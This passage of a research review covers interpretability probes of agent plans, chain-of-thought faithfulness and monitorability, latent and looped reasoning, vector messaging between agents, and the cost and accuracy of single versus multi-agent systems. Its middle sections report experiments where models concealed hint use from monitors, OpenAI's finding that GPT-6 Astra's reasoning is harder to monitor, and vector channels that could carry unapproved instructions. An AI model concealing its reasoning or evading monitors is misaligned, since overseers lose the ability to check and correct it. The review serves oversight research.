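| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information at the line break. None of the other 13 models exceeded 7% there. They seem to refer back to the last word of the first line when they need a rhyme, so the information that the probe found at the line break had almost no influence on what they wrote. A monitor built on such a probe would report a plan in all three large models, but changing the plan at that point would work in only one of them.

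In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui traced the effect to five attention heads, small components that move information between positions in the text. The five heads reproduced about 90% of the strongest effect the researchers could get by replacing the activations at the line break in a single layer. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples for each, and nobody knows why this model differs from the others. Ma and Rui also point out that successfully replacing activations shows what the inserted information can do. Further tests would be needed to show that the model uses this information when nobody intervenes.

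### A language model's map of a maze

An agent on a real task has to keep track of its surroundings as well as its next words. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied the language model GPT-OSS-20B as it moved towards a goal through square grids with 7 to 15 cells on each side. The model saw the whole grid as text, reasoned in writing and then chose one step at a time.

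Before the model began to reason, a probe identified the contents of about 70% of the cells from its activations. The probe placed the agent and the goal within two cells of their true positions on average, but it often missed walls. A simpler linear probe, the kind that worked well in Sokoban, got only about 39% of cells right. The information is in a more complicated form, so extracting it took a more powerful probe, which makes it harder to be sure what the model itself represents.

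Arghal and colleagues then asked whether the model's moves made sense on the decoded map, even where that map was wrong. On average, 82.5% of the moves were among the best available on that map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% would have been correct on the decoded map. They infer that many of the agent's errors come from an inaccurate picture of its surroundings rather than a failure to pursue the goal. This distinction could be useful to an overseer, who would respond differently to an agent that misread a hotel's address than to one pursuing a different goal.

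The fit between the moves and the decoded map is weaker evidence than it seems. The moves fit the real grid even better, so the map leaves out things the model takes into account. On an open grid, two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so many of the same moves will fit even an inaccurate map by chance. The fit improved when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but allowing more positions also makes any given move more likely to fit.

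They also used probes to predict the model's coming moves. A probe predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time after the model had finished reasoning, compared with 41.5% before it had started. Using activations from before the reasoning, the best probe got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would do so about 0.1% of the time, so the activations contain some of the plan, but far too little for a person to approve or reject it.

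Changing the agent's behaviour was even harder. Patching a single layer at the positions where probes had decoded the map had no effect. The model's choices changed only when the researchers replaced the activations in all layers at once, either where the model read the grid or just before it gave its move. Replacing everything the model has computed about a grid is close to showing it another grid, so the result doesn't show where a plan is. Arghal and colleagues leave the causal link between the decoded map and the agent's behaviour as an open problem.

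In another experiment, which needed no probes, they placed a key in grids that had no door, where it was useless. The agent picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short, it collected the key in 67.3% of runs. The researchers suggest that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. Unlike the key-collecting agents of Langosco and colleagues, this model was given its goal in writing, but other influences still affected its route.

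### How far unwritten plans reach

These tasks are very different from the long plans that cause most concern. The Sokoban network has 1.29 million parameters, and the largest Qwen-3 model in the planning study has about 11,000 times as many. The Sokoban network also stores information about each square at the corresponding position in its activations, so researchers knew where to look. A plan for a trip to Lisbon has no such layout, and a probe would detect only what researchers had thought to look for, such as whether the model will book the cheaper hotel.

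In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how many steps models can plan without writing anything. Their puzzles consist of several equally long paths from one point. The model is given all the connections and the end of one path, and has to name the first step towards it. Nothing near the start shows which path is right, so the model has to trace the connections. A tiny transformer learned to do this for three steps, and versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B with extra training on the puzzles managed five. GPT-5.4 reached seven with only a few examples in its prompt and its reasoning switched off. When models could write out their steps, they solved puzzles of 20 steps, the longest in the study, after very little training. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) used probes and similarly found that models look only a short way ahead while they write a chain of thought.

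However, seven steps may not be a fixed limit. Xu and colleagues couldn't give GPT-5.4 extra training, so its figure is a lower bound. Models trained on five-step puzzles could solve some eight-step puzzles, although training directly on eight steps had failed. Saparov and colleagues had earlier taught small transformers to handle at least 15 steps by mixing easy puzzles with hard ones. Models seem to struggle mainly with discovering the method when only the final answer is rewarded, and different training could remove that difficulty.

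If the limit does hold more widely, an agent that plans many steps ahead has to put much of its reasoning into text, where people can look for it, though what they read there may not be reliable. Short unwritten plans can also do harm. For example, an agent may need only one step to favour one hotel over another for a hidden reason.

*EWAM* (2026) studied a system closer to practical agents, a robot-control model in which a single network interprets a scene, predicts how it will look and moves the arms. When the researchers blocked the network's access to its video representations in the middle layers, its success rate fell from 92.8% to 0.25%. They also replaced its predicted future with one from a different episode. In all five cases of one bottle-handling task, the robot began by following the other episode's arm movement, even though its own bottle was in a different position. These results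 show that such interventions can work outside puzzles, but the designers had trained this model to predict, so it isn't an example of planning that arose by itself.

For language agents on long tasks, most of the evidence still comes from probes. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) found that an agent's activations just before an action can be used to predict whether it will soon need something from its memory. It describes its claims as predictive, not causal. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) looks for signs of upcoming events in models' activations as they write stories, and treats reading an event from the activations and steering the story as separate tests.

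Training may increase planning faster than researchers learn to detect it. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training on text puts little pressure on a model to plan, because the model is given the correct next word whatever it predicted. In reinforcement learning, a model's earlier choices affect what it faces next, and developers increasingly use this method to train agents on whole tasks. Studies that trace features through open models with more than 8 billion parameters are still rare, partly because few transcoders exist for them. A developer who calls one part of a system an executor therefore has no reliable way to check that it isn't also a planner, and has to limit the harm it could do by restricting its permissions.

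## Experiments on whether reasoning and messages can be read

Probes recover only fragments of a language model's plans. A divided system may avoid this difficulty if its parts communicate in text, because a separate planner has to pass its plan to the executor and, as Drexler argued, people can read it on the way. But the parts can also send each other their activations, which are lists of numbers, called vectors, that nobody can read directly. Even a plan in plain English may misstate why the planner chose it.

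### Faithfulness and monitorability

Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. A behaviour is monitorable if a monitor, either a person or another model, can read the model's output and detect the behaviour more reliably than a simple baseline, such as always giving the most common verdict.

Suppose build A writes that it chose a hotel because it was the closest to the venue, when a sentence on the hotel's website had swayed it. The explanation is unfaithful. A monitor with a map can still catch the error if another hotel is closer, but if the claim about distance happens to be true, the monitor can't tell from the text that the explanation is unfaithful. An explanation can also be faithful but mistaken. A planner might accurately describe how it applied a fare rule that it had misunderstood, and a monitor that doesn't know the rule would approve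 the plan.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that researchers often treat evidence for one of these properties as evidence for the other. They illustrate the difference with two studies of DeepSeek-14B, a model that writes out its reasoning.

In the first study, the model looked for security flaws in computer code. The researchers found a pattern in its activations that accompanied identifying a flaw. Removing this pattern changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random patterns changed it in 5 to 11. This is some evidence that the written step reflects the computation, though the statistical significance is borderline. Three OpenAI models then judged whether each analysis was correct, partly correct or incorrect. They had the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference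 answer, but their joint verdict matched the human verdict in only 42% of cases. Calling every analysis correct would have matched it in 53%. Two human experts with the same material agreed with each other much better than the models' joint verdict agreed with either of them, so the material contained usable evidence.

In the second study, the model answered factual questions, and some prompts included a claim that an expert favoured a particular wrong answer. GPT-5.4, acting as the monitor, correctly determined whether the claim had changed the answer in all 22 test cases. A rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the written reasoning did not improve accuracy. About 73% of the reasoning texts mentioned the expert, but seven attempts to locate the claim's effect inside the network failed, so there was no way to check whether those mentions were faithful.

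The studies are small, and the first offers little evidence of faithfulness. They give clearer evidence that a monitor can fail even when it has all the relevant material, and that it can succeed without using the reasoning. A designer of build B has to test the critic on plans with known faults, because clear explanations from the planner don't make the critic competent.

The text the monitor receives also matters. A provider may release a summary instead of the raw reasoning, and Li and colleagues point out that a summary can remove hesitations and self-corrections or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. A firm that builds an agent on another company's model may therefore be able to read less of the model's reasoning than that company can.

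### Reasoning in vectors

Writing out a chain of thought takes time because the model has to produce it one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. Latent reasoning is faster. At each step, the model uses the vector from its last layer as its next input instead of choosing a token, so nothing readable appears until it gives its answer.

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested how much harder a model is to monitor when it reasons in vectors. They compared four versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. One writes out its reasoning, one answers immediately, and two were trained to reason in vectors, one by a method called CODI and the other by SIM-CoT. The models solved school mathematics problems and answered common-sense questions. In some prompts, the user hinted at the correct answer by suggesting it. A model counted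 as relying on the hint if it gave that answer with the hint and a different one without it. The monitor saw only the run with the hint and had to detect whether the model had relied on it.

The original models used hints at very different rates, which could have distorted the comparison. The researchers therefore gave each version extra training that taught it to rely on hints, and during this training they saved copies that relied on hints at different rates. They scored the monitors by AUROC, the chance that a monitor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case of reliance than to a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1.

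The table compares two monitors: a language model trained to detect reliance from text, and a probe that reads the network's activations at the answer. The figures are averages over the saved copies, calculated from the scores Ferreira and colleagues report for unfamiliar questions and the changes they report from familiar ones. They may be off by 0.01 because of rounding.

| How the model reasons | Mathematics, text | Mathematics, probe | Common sense, text | Common sense, probe |
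|---|---|---|---|---|
| In writing | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| In vectors (CODI) | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| In vectors (SIM-CoT) | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Not at all | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.94 |

Only the first version gives the text monitor any reasoning to read. This helped in mathematics, where the model's answer differed from its last written calculation in 79% of cases where it relied on the hint and in 4% of other cases. The written reasoning was much less useful for common-sense questions, probably because a model can find a plausible argument for almost any answer. When the researchers created a mismatch by substituting reasoning from a random question, the monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

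They also tried to turn the vectors back into words. One method, the logit lens, shows which words a vector is closest to producing. It raised the text monitor's score for both latent models to about 0.89 in mathematics, but didn't help with common-sense questions. SIM-CoT comes with a decoder trained to reconstruct a written step from each vector. On common-sense questions, it produced the same uninformative phrase about "People" every time.

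Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to the network matter more than whether the model reasons in words or vectors. But latent reasoning did make the mathematics harder to monitor for someone who can read only text. The probes were also less dependable than the table suggests. On a new set of common-sense questions, the probe's score fell from 0.91 to 0.74 for CODI, from 0.78 to 0.53 (close to guessing) for SIM-CoT, and only from 0.81 to 0.76 for the model that writes its reasoning. All these results come from one small model specially trained to use hints, so they may not carry over to larger models or to behaviour that arises without such training.

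### Looped models

A looped model writes out its reasoning but passes each token through the same layers several times, which allows more unwritten computation between tokens. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) varied the number of loops in two small models, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking and Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, testing six and eight loops as well as the usual four.

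In five of the eight tasks, the prompt included the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. In the other three, it included a condition the model should take into account. Another model, Qwen3.8-27B, judged whether the chain of thought openly relied on this information.

Their monitorability score accounts for answers the model may get right without the guess. Suppose it answers correctly 40% of the time without the guess and 80% of the time with it. Then at least half of its correct answers with the guess depend on the guess. If the monitor flags a quarter of all the correct answers given with the guess, that is half of the minimum, so the score is 50%. The score is capped at 100% and does not account for false alarms.

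More loops made the reasoning less revealing on three tasks when the models were instructed to keep the guess out of their reasoning. For the smaller model, going from four loops to eight lowered the score from 77.9% to 41.8% in logic, from 40.8% to 23.6% in science and from 54.4% to 43.6% in engineering. The other five tasks showed no consistent decline. Changes in how often the models were right or how much they wrote did not explain the drops. But six and eight loops also differ from the models' normal setting, which could itself change how they write.

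Wang and colleagues also compared Nanbeige4.2-3B, which passes each token through its 22 layers twice, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. When told to conceal the information, it scored 78.8% on average, and the ordinary models scored between 66.2% and 79.3%. Without that instruction, it scored higher than all six. The models differ in training as well as architecture, so the comparison could miss a moderate effect of looping, but it shows that a looped model can be as monitorable as an ordinary one.

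The two studies differ on where written reasoning is most useful. Ferreira and colleagues found it most revealing in mathematics, whereas Wang and colleagues found drops only in technical subjects. The test conditions may explain the difference. The models in Ferreira's study wrote a few lines of arithmetic and were not told to hide anything. The Ouro models wrote thousands of tokens on the three affected tasks, and the clearest drops appeared when they had been told to conceal the guess. A contradiction in a short calculation may therefore be good evidence about an ordinary mistake but a poor safeguard against a model with a reason to hide what it is doing.

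### OpenAI's statement on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is harder to monitor than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall, and that it found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning within ordinary, unrelated text.

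The decline may extend beyond tests of deliberate evasion. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, an essay on LessWrong, quotes OpenAI as reporting a decrease on its standard evaluations too. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, Astra scored significantly lower than Sol at most lengths of output, so output length doesn't seem to explain the whole difference.

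OpenAI's assurance that Astra behaves better is harder to check if Astra's reasoning reveals less. In a 9 September update to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not show that the model is reliable. It advised readers to consider those results together with the limits of its monitoring.

Nobody outside OpenAI has established the cause of the decline. Wang and colleagues mention two possible explanations: a more capable model may need to write less to reach an answer, or Astra may use a looped architecture, as they say people have speculated. Their own results show that looping does not necessarily make a model less monitorable, but they tested only small models.

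Fortune (2026) reported that Astra's looped architecture alarmed several safety experts, mainly because they feared other companies would take the technique further, until models' reasoning became completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. Gizmodo noted that Pachocki had co-written a 2025 paper that described chain-of-thought monitoring as valuable but "fragile".

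If build B ran on a less monitorable model, a person could still read and approve the plan, but the planner's reasons for it would be harder to check.

### Agents that send each other vectors

Even the plan can become unreadable if the agents stop communicating in text. Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, built such a system, Interlat, to keep the information that is lost when a model turns its internal activity into words. They cite an estimate that a token carries about 15 bits of information and a vector of internal activity about 40,000.

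Interlat has two agents, a sender and a receiver, which work much like a planner and an executor. As the sender writes a plan, the system records the vector from the sender's last layer just before each token. A small trained network, the adapter, converts these vectors into a form that the receiver can take as part of its input. Training encourages the receiver to respond differently to vectors from the right task than to vectors from another task, so that it learns to use the message and not just the request.

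The researchers tested the system on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. The table shows how often the receiver, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, completed the tasks.

| What the receiver works from | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors | 70.5% | 65.4% |
| The same plan as text | 64.3% | 62.4% |
| No message | 62.1% | 62.2% |
| Full written plans, in a separately trained baseline | 67.1% | 64.9% |

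Vectors did best, but on new tasks they led the strongest baseline by only half a percentage point. When the researchers substituted vectors from another task, success on familiar tasks fell to 61.4%, about the same as with no message, so the receiver was using the content of the vectors. Interlat solved 36.9% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 38.4% for the baseline trained on written reasoning, but it did slightly better than that baseline on the hardest problems.

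The largest gain was in speed. Shortening the message to eight vectors cut the time to produce it from 9.19 seconds to 0.39, a speedup of about 24 times. A sender trained to write such short messages needed only 0.20 seconds. With that sender, the receiver completed 66.4% of familiar tasks but only 60.5% of new ones, no better than with no message.

A person can read less of the exchange in the short version than in the full one. The full version still produces a written plan alongside the vectors. A person could read that plan, but the receiver might act on information it leaves out. In the short version, the trained sender reasons in vectors from the start and writes no plan. Du and colleagues acknowledge that this makes debugging, monitoring and failure analysis harder, and that such messages could in theory bypass safety mechanisms designed for language. However, they found that messages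 from different kinds of task form distinct groups when plotted. An overseer might learn from such a plot that a message concerns hotels, but not which hotel the sender recommends.

In *HyLaT*, Mou, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise in which each agent sends its reasoning as six vectors and its conclusion as text. They trained copies of Llama-3.2-1B to communicate this way and had three of them debate questions from eight datasets over two rounds. For comparison, they trained other copies on the same data to use only text, or to use only vectors until the final round.

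| How the agents communicate | Average accuracy | Tokens per question | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 58.4% | 505 | 5.47 |
| Reasoning in vectors, conclusions in text | 57.8% | 72 | 1.47 |
| Vectors only until the final round | 56.2% | 57 | 0.70 |

The mixed system was nearly as accurate as the text system and almost four times as fast. A reader could see that an agent answered B in the first round and C in the second, but not which argument had changed its answer. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that the vector part is opaque and call decoding it an open problem. Their models are very small, so the speedup might differ in the large models that commercial agents use.

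### Why dividing a system doesn't guarantee readable plans

A system of several models can be harder to read than a single model, because the messages between its parts only have to be usable by the part that receives them. If build B's planner sent its plan to the executor as eight vectors, the user could not read the plan before the booking. Build A, which has one model and an ordinary chain of thought, would then be easier to read.

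Build B's plan is readable because a person or a critic has to approve it in text. In a mixed system like HyLaT, though, the text might include a hotel and a price while the vectors carried instructions nobody had approved. The designer would have to remove the vector channel or limit the executor to the instructions in the text.

Many developers currently have to use text because exchanging vectors requires access to a model's internal activity, which companies that offer their models only through an online interface usually don't provide. An airline's agent and a hotel's agent that run on such models will have to communicate in text. A company that runs all of its agents on its own models has the access it needs, and a large gain in speed would give it a reason to switch to vectors.

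## Experiments comparing the performance of one agent and several

Developers are unlikely to build a safer system if it costs much more or succeeds much less often than a riskier one. Whether several agents outperform one therefore matters for safety, even in tests where nothing dangerous can happen. If dividing an agent into several improved its work, developers would have less commercial reason to remove the separations. If it made the work worse, someone would have to accept that loss for the sake of control, and experiments can measure how large the loss is.

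### Counting what each system spends

Many studies compare a team of agents with one model that answers once. The team usually reads and writes far more text. A single model also does better if it thinks for longer, or if it answers several times and a program picks the most common answer. A team can therefore outperform a single model because it used more computation, even if working together didn't help.

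Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a formula for debates, in which agents answer a question, read each other's answers and then answer again. It converts the cost of a debate into the number of independent answers that would use the same number of tokens:

equivalent answers = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

Suppose K agents debate for T rounds, and r is the share of an ordinary call's tokens that the model writes instead of reads. Each agent answers once per round, which makes KT calls. In every round after the first, each agent also reads the latest message from each of the K − 1 others. Three agents that debate for two rounds make six calls and read six messages. If r is 0.5, reading a message takes half as many tokens as a call, so the debate uses as many tokens as 6 + 3 = 9 independent answers. Five agents that debate for three rounds use as many as 35. A fair test would compare the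 three-agent debate with a vote over nine answers instead of with a single answer.

Researchers can match money, time or tool use as well as tokens, but a comparison that matches one of these may leave the others unequal. Exact equality isn't always necessary. If a team fails to beat a single agent with a smaller budget, it has shown no benefit from communication. Beating a single agent with at least as large a budget shows a real gain over that agent. But a win over an agent with a smaller budget is inconclusive, because the team's extra resources may explain it.

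### The data-processing argument

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect one agent to do at least as well as several on the same reasoning budget. The reason is the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, which implies that a summary cannot contain more information about the right answer than the material it summarises.

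Suppose build C's flight sub-agent reads 40 fares and sends the orchestrator three lines about them. An agent that had all 40 fares in its context could write the same three lines and make the same decision from them. Its best possible result is therefore at least as good as the orchestrator's, and it may be better, because the three lines may leave out the fare that mattered. In general,

lowest possible error with the full context ≤ lowest possible error with the messages

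The argument assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of everything in its context, but real models overlook things in long texts. The argument also assumes that the messages contain nothing from outside that context, which is false if a sub-agent has searched a website that the single agent never saw. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi adds that the theorem concerns an ideal reader. A real model can improve its answer by computing for longer on text it already has. Discussion between agents is one way to do this, but only experiments can show whether it is a good way.

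### Linked questions on equal budgets

Tran and Kiela tested Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models answered questions that require several linked facts (multi-hop questions), such as where the architect of a particular conference centre was born. Each system could use up to a fixed number of thinking tokens (the tokens of intermediate reasoning), which a team had to divide among its members.

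The table gives the average share of correct answers across the four models and two question sets. In the sequential team, a planner breaks the question into steps, workers carry out the steps one after another, and another model instance combines the results. In the team with parallel roles, two members try to answer the question, a third collects facts, and a fourth looks for pitfalls.

| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent | Sequential team | Debate | Parallel roles |
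|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 36.3% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 36.5% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 38.1% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 39.8% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 41.7% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.3% |

Teams led only at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. The budget excludes prompts and final answers, so the teams' additional calls may have helped them at that budget. From 500 tokens up, the single agent had the highest average, but by 5,000 tokens debate and parallel roles nearly matched it. The sequential team, the team most like build B, stayed about four points behind the single agent.

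The budget was also only an upper limit. With 1,000 tokens allowed, Gemini 2.5 Flash used roughly 200 to 300 when it worked alone and about twice that when it worked as a sequential team, so the single agent did better with fewer tokens. The sequential team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities, which sometimes uncovered the right answer and sometimes led the team away from the question. Of 1,175 questions, the team correctly answered 72 that the single agent got wrong, and the single agent correctly answered 124 that the team got wrong.

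Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model, was an exception to the averages. On the harder set of questions, it did better in debate than alone at every budget from 500 tokens upwards, scoring 47.0% against 41.9% at 5,000 tokens. The differences are within the margin of error but consistently favor debate. Telling the single agent to consider different interpretations of the question before answering raised its score at 5,000 tokens to 45.5%.

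To find out when a team outperforms a single agent, Tran and Kiela damaged the text given to Qwen3. The single agent still did better than the sequential team when 30% of the tokens were masked or replaced with random ones, but the team did better at 70%. Deleting tokens or adding irrelevant sentences did not give the team a lasting advantage. Dividing the work thus helped when misleading or corrupted text made it hard to sustain one line of reasoning, but real agents rarely receive text in which most of the words are wrong.

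### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

Question-answering tests leave out most of what agents do. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team on tasks that require many steps and tool use. In an independent team, the agents work separately and nobody compares their results before combining them. A centralised team resembles build C, with an orchestrator that also checks the sub-agents' results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate, and a hybrid team combines an orchestrator with some direct messages between sub-agents. The later version of the study covers 260 combinations of model, task and architecture, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

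The changes in the table are relative to the single agent. For example, the orchestrator raised success in financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%.

| Task | One agent's success | Change with an orchestrator | Change with independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
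| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |

The financial tasks can be split into parts that agents can work on at the same time. To assess a merger, one agent can read the news, another can read the company's official filings, and a third can examine the effect on operations. In Minecraft, each step depends on the last. A single agent making a stone wall looks up the recipe, places the stone and crafts the wall. A team of agents had one research the recipe, another check the inventory and a third do the crafting, although only the third did anything necessary. All four kinds of team did worse than a single agent on the Minecraft tasks, by 39% to 70%.

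The token budgets may not have been equal. Kim and colleagues state that they matched the total number of reasoning tokens, at about 4,800 per trial. But they also report that the teams took 1.6 to 6.2 times as many turns as the single agent, and in one passage they describe these figures as multiples of the single agent's token budget. Part of the gain in finance may therefore come from extra computation. Extra computation can't explain the losses in Minecraft, so the losses are the more reliable result.

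Kim and colleagues also conclude that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds at about 45% of a task's instances, and they call this their most robust finding. However, the statistical term for how the single agent's success rate changes the benefit of more agents does not pass their strictest checks. The term for the success rate itself does, but it may reflect little more than how easy a task is. A low success rate also isn't enough for more agents to help, since the orchestrator made results worse even on the command-line tasks, where the single agent's rate was low. The software and command-line results come from only 20 tasks each, and the newest models tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025.

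### How errors spread through a team

In the same study, Kim and colleagues estimated how far mistakes spread from one agent to the rest of the work. They used the tokens in each system's record to count the extra work caused by coordination failures. On a scale where the single agent scores 1, independent teams scored 17.2, decentralised teams 7.8, hybrid teams 5.1 and centralised teams 4.4. An orchestrator that checked each result before using it limited the spread of errors much better than a program that only joined the results. It also reduced the share of cases in which an agent forgot something established earlier, from 24.1% in independent teams to 8.3%.

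On average, independent teams failed at 63% of tasks, centralised teams at 53.7% and the single agent at 53.4%. Independent teams therefore failed about 1.2 times as often as the single agent, so the figures above don't mean that they failed 17 times as often. After the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, such as their efficiency, the spread of errors no longer helped to predict success.

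This supports having build C's orchestrator check the combined itinerary before anyone pays. It doesn't suggest that build C would then make fewer mistakes than build A, because on average the orchestrator only raised the team's performance to that of a single agent.

### An audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also re-examined the published tables of nine studies, which contain 516 multi-agent configurations. In 123 comparisons, a team of agents beat a single answer from one model. In 53 of these, the team was no longer ahead when compared with a vote over several answers. On average, teams were 4.2 percentage points less accurate than votes or single agents with matched resources.

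The clearest case is a study by Choi and colleagues, which covered 14 pairings of models and tests. One answer from one model was right 67.0% of the time. Five agents that debated were right 71.5% of the time, while a simple vote over the answers the same agents gave before debating was right 74.7% of the time. Debating therefore lowered accuracy by about three points and took more computation than the vote.

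In an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that debate scored 56.7% on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, while a vote over 16 answers scored 58.1% with fewer tokens. The difference is too small to rule out a modest advantage for either method. More important for safety, after debating, the agents all gave the same wrong answer on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. A person who takes agreement among agents as a sign that a plan is sound could be misled if the agents agree only because they persuaded one another.

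In another test, each of five agents received only part of the evidence, so they had to share what they knew in a debate. They chose correctly 18.2% of the time, worse than guessing among the four options. One agent with all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time and used about a thirtieth of the tokens. The debate beat a vote among agents with partial evidence, which scored 1.0% on a similar budget, but the agents did better with messages taken from unrelated questions than with the real ones. The test used a small model, which may be unusually bad at this. Still, a designer who gives sub-agents only fragments of a request, for security or privacy, can't assume they will put the fragments back together.

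The audit is a recent preprint by a single author. Its data include the results of Tran and Kiela and some of those of Kim and colleagues, so it does not independently confirm their findings. The nine studies are not a random sample. Six were designed as sceptical audits, and one contributes 180 of the 516 configurations, so the average of 4.2 points describes these studies and not teams of agents in general. The comparison of votes with single answers is more widely useful, because it shows how easily a weak baseline can create an apparent benefit.

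### When several agents win

Other researchers have reported large advantages for dividing the work. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, set out three of these results alongside the sceptical ones:

- Tang and colleagues proved that the relative advantage of a team grows without limit as a task gets longer. Their team gets several attempts at every step, which they assume fail independently, and the proof doesn't charge the team for them.
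- Meyerson and colleagues completed a million steps of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, without an error. They gave each step to a fresh agent and used votes to choose the move.
- Jwalapuram and colleagues gave GPT-5 a task about investors' transactions buried in long tables of prices. Voting over several answers scored 57.0%. A division of work designed by experts, with separate agents for each investor, scored 96.5% and cost about 16% more.

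The last result depended heavily on the design. Six frameworks that arrange agents automatically gained at most 6.6 points on the same task. The experts' design raised the older GPT-4o only from 22.1% to 22.6%. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also notes that the two systems had different tools.

Anchan and Sen reconcile these findings with a model of two costs. As a single agent works, its context fills up, and each step becomes more likely to fail. A fresh agent has an uncluttered context but starts from a note that may leave something out. Dividing the work pays when the failures it avoids outweigh those that the handoffs cause. If every additional token in the context adds equally to the chance of failure, and a new agent takes over after every step, division wins for tasks with more than

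2(h + λs) / (λk)

steps. Here h is the cost of a handoff, roughly the additional chance of failure it causes, λ is the additional chance of failure per token in the context, k is the number of tokens each step adds, and s is the length of the note.

Suppose an agent is checking a ledger in which each transaction adds 400 tokens to its context. Every 1,000 tokens in context add 0.5 percentage points to the chance of a mistake, each handoff adds two points, and the handoff note is 300 tokens long. The formula gives 2(0.02 + 0.0015) / 0.002 = 21.5, so for ledgers of 22 or more transactions, using a fresh agent for each transaction leads to fewer expected mistakes than using one agent throughout. Handing over a little less often is better still. In long tasks, the best interval between handoffs is about √(2h / λk) steps, or four to five transactions in this example.

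If a crowded context does no harm, λ is zero and no task is long enough to justify a handoff. The data-processing argument covers this case. The million-step puzzle is at the other extreme. For a system to have a reasonable chance of finishing it, each handoff can reduce the chance of success by no more than about one part in a million. That is possible because the next agent needs to know only the positions of the disks. A half-finished negotiation with a hotel would be much harder to hand over so completely.

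Anchan and Sen tested the model on ledgers with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They measured how the failure rate rose as the context grew and how much handoffs hurt performance, without running the full divided system. They predicted from these measurements that dividing the work would outperform a single agent from about 10 transactions. They then compared one agent with a chain of agents that each handled five transactions.

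| Transactions in the ledger | Final balance right, one agent | Final balance right, chain of agents |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

The chain outperformed the single agent at every length tested, as predicted. But the researchers didn't test ledgers short enough for the single agent to win, so the length at which the chain overtakes it is unconfirmed. They settled some details of the analysis only after all the runs were complete, and their estimate of how much handoffs reduce performance is so imprecise that the effect could be zero. The two systems had equal budgets per step, but not in total. The chain wrote twice as much text as the single agent on the shortest ledgers and about the same amount on the longest. On the longest ledgers, however, the single agent read ten times as much as the chain, because it reread its whole history at every step.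 Which system is cheaper therefore depends on whether a developer pays mainly for reading or for writing.

Having several agents vote at each step can reduce errors further, but the failures they share limit how low the error rate can go. Suppose 5.5% of attempts at a step fail, and 12% of the time a common cause makes all the attempts succeed or fail together. However many agents vote, the group will still fail about 12% × 5.5% = 0.7% of the time. Other patterns of shared failure with the same correlation could leave a limit as high as 3.1%. Critics with the same blind spots face the same kind of limit. A single agent that thinks for longer also has a limit, so with a large enough budget, the approach with the lower limit is better.

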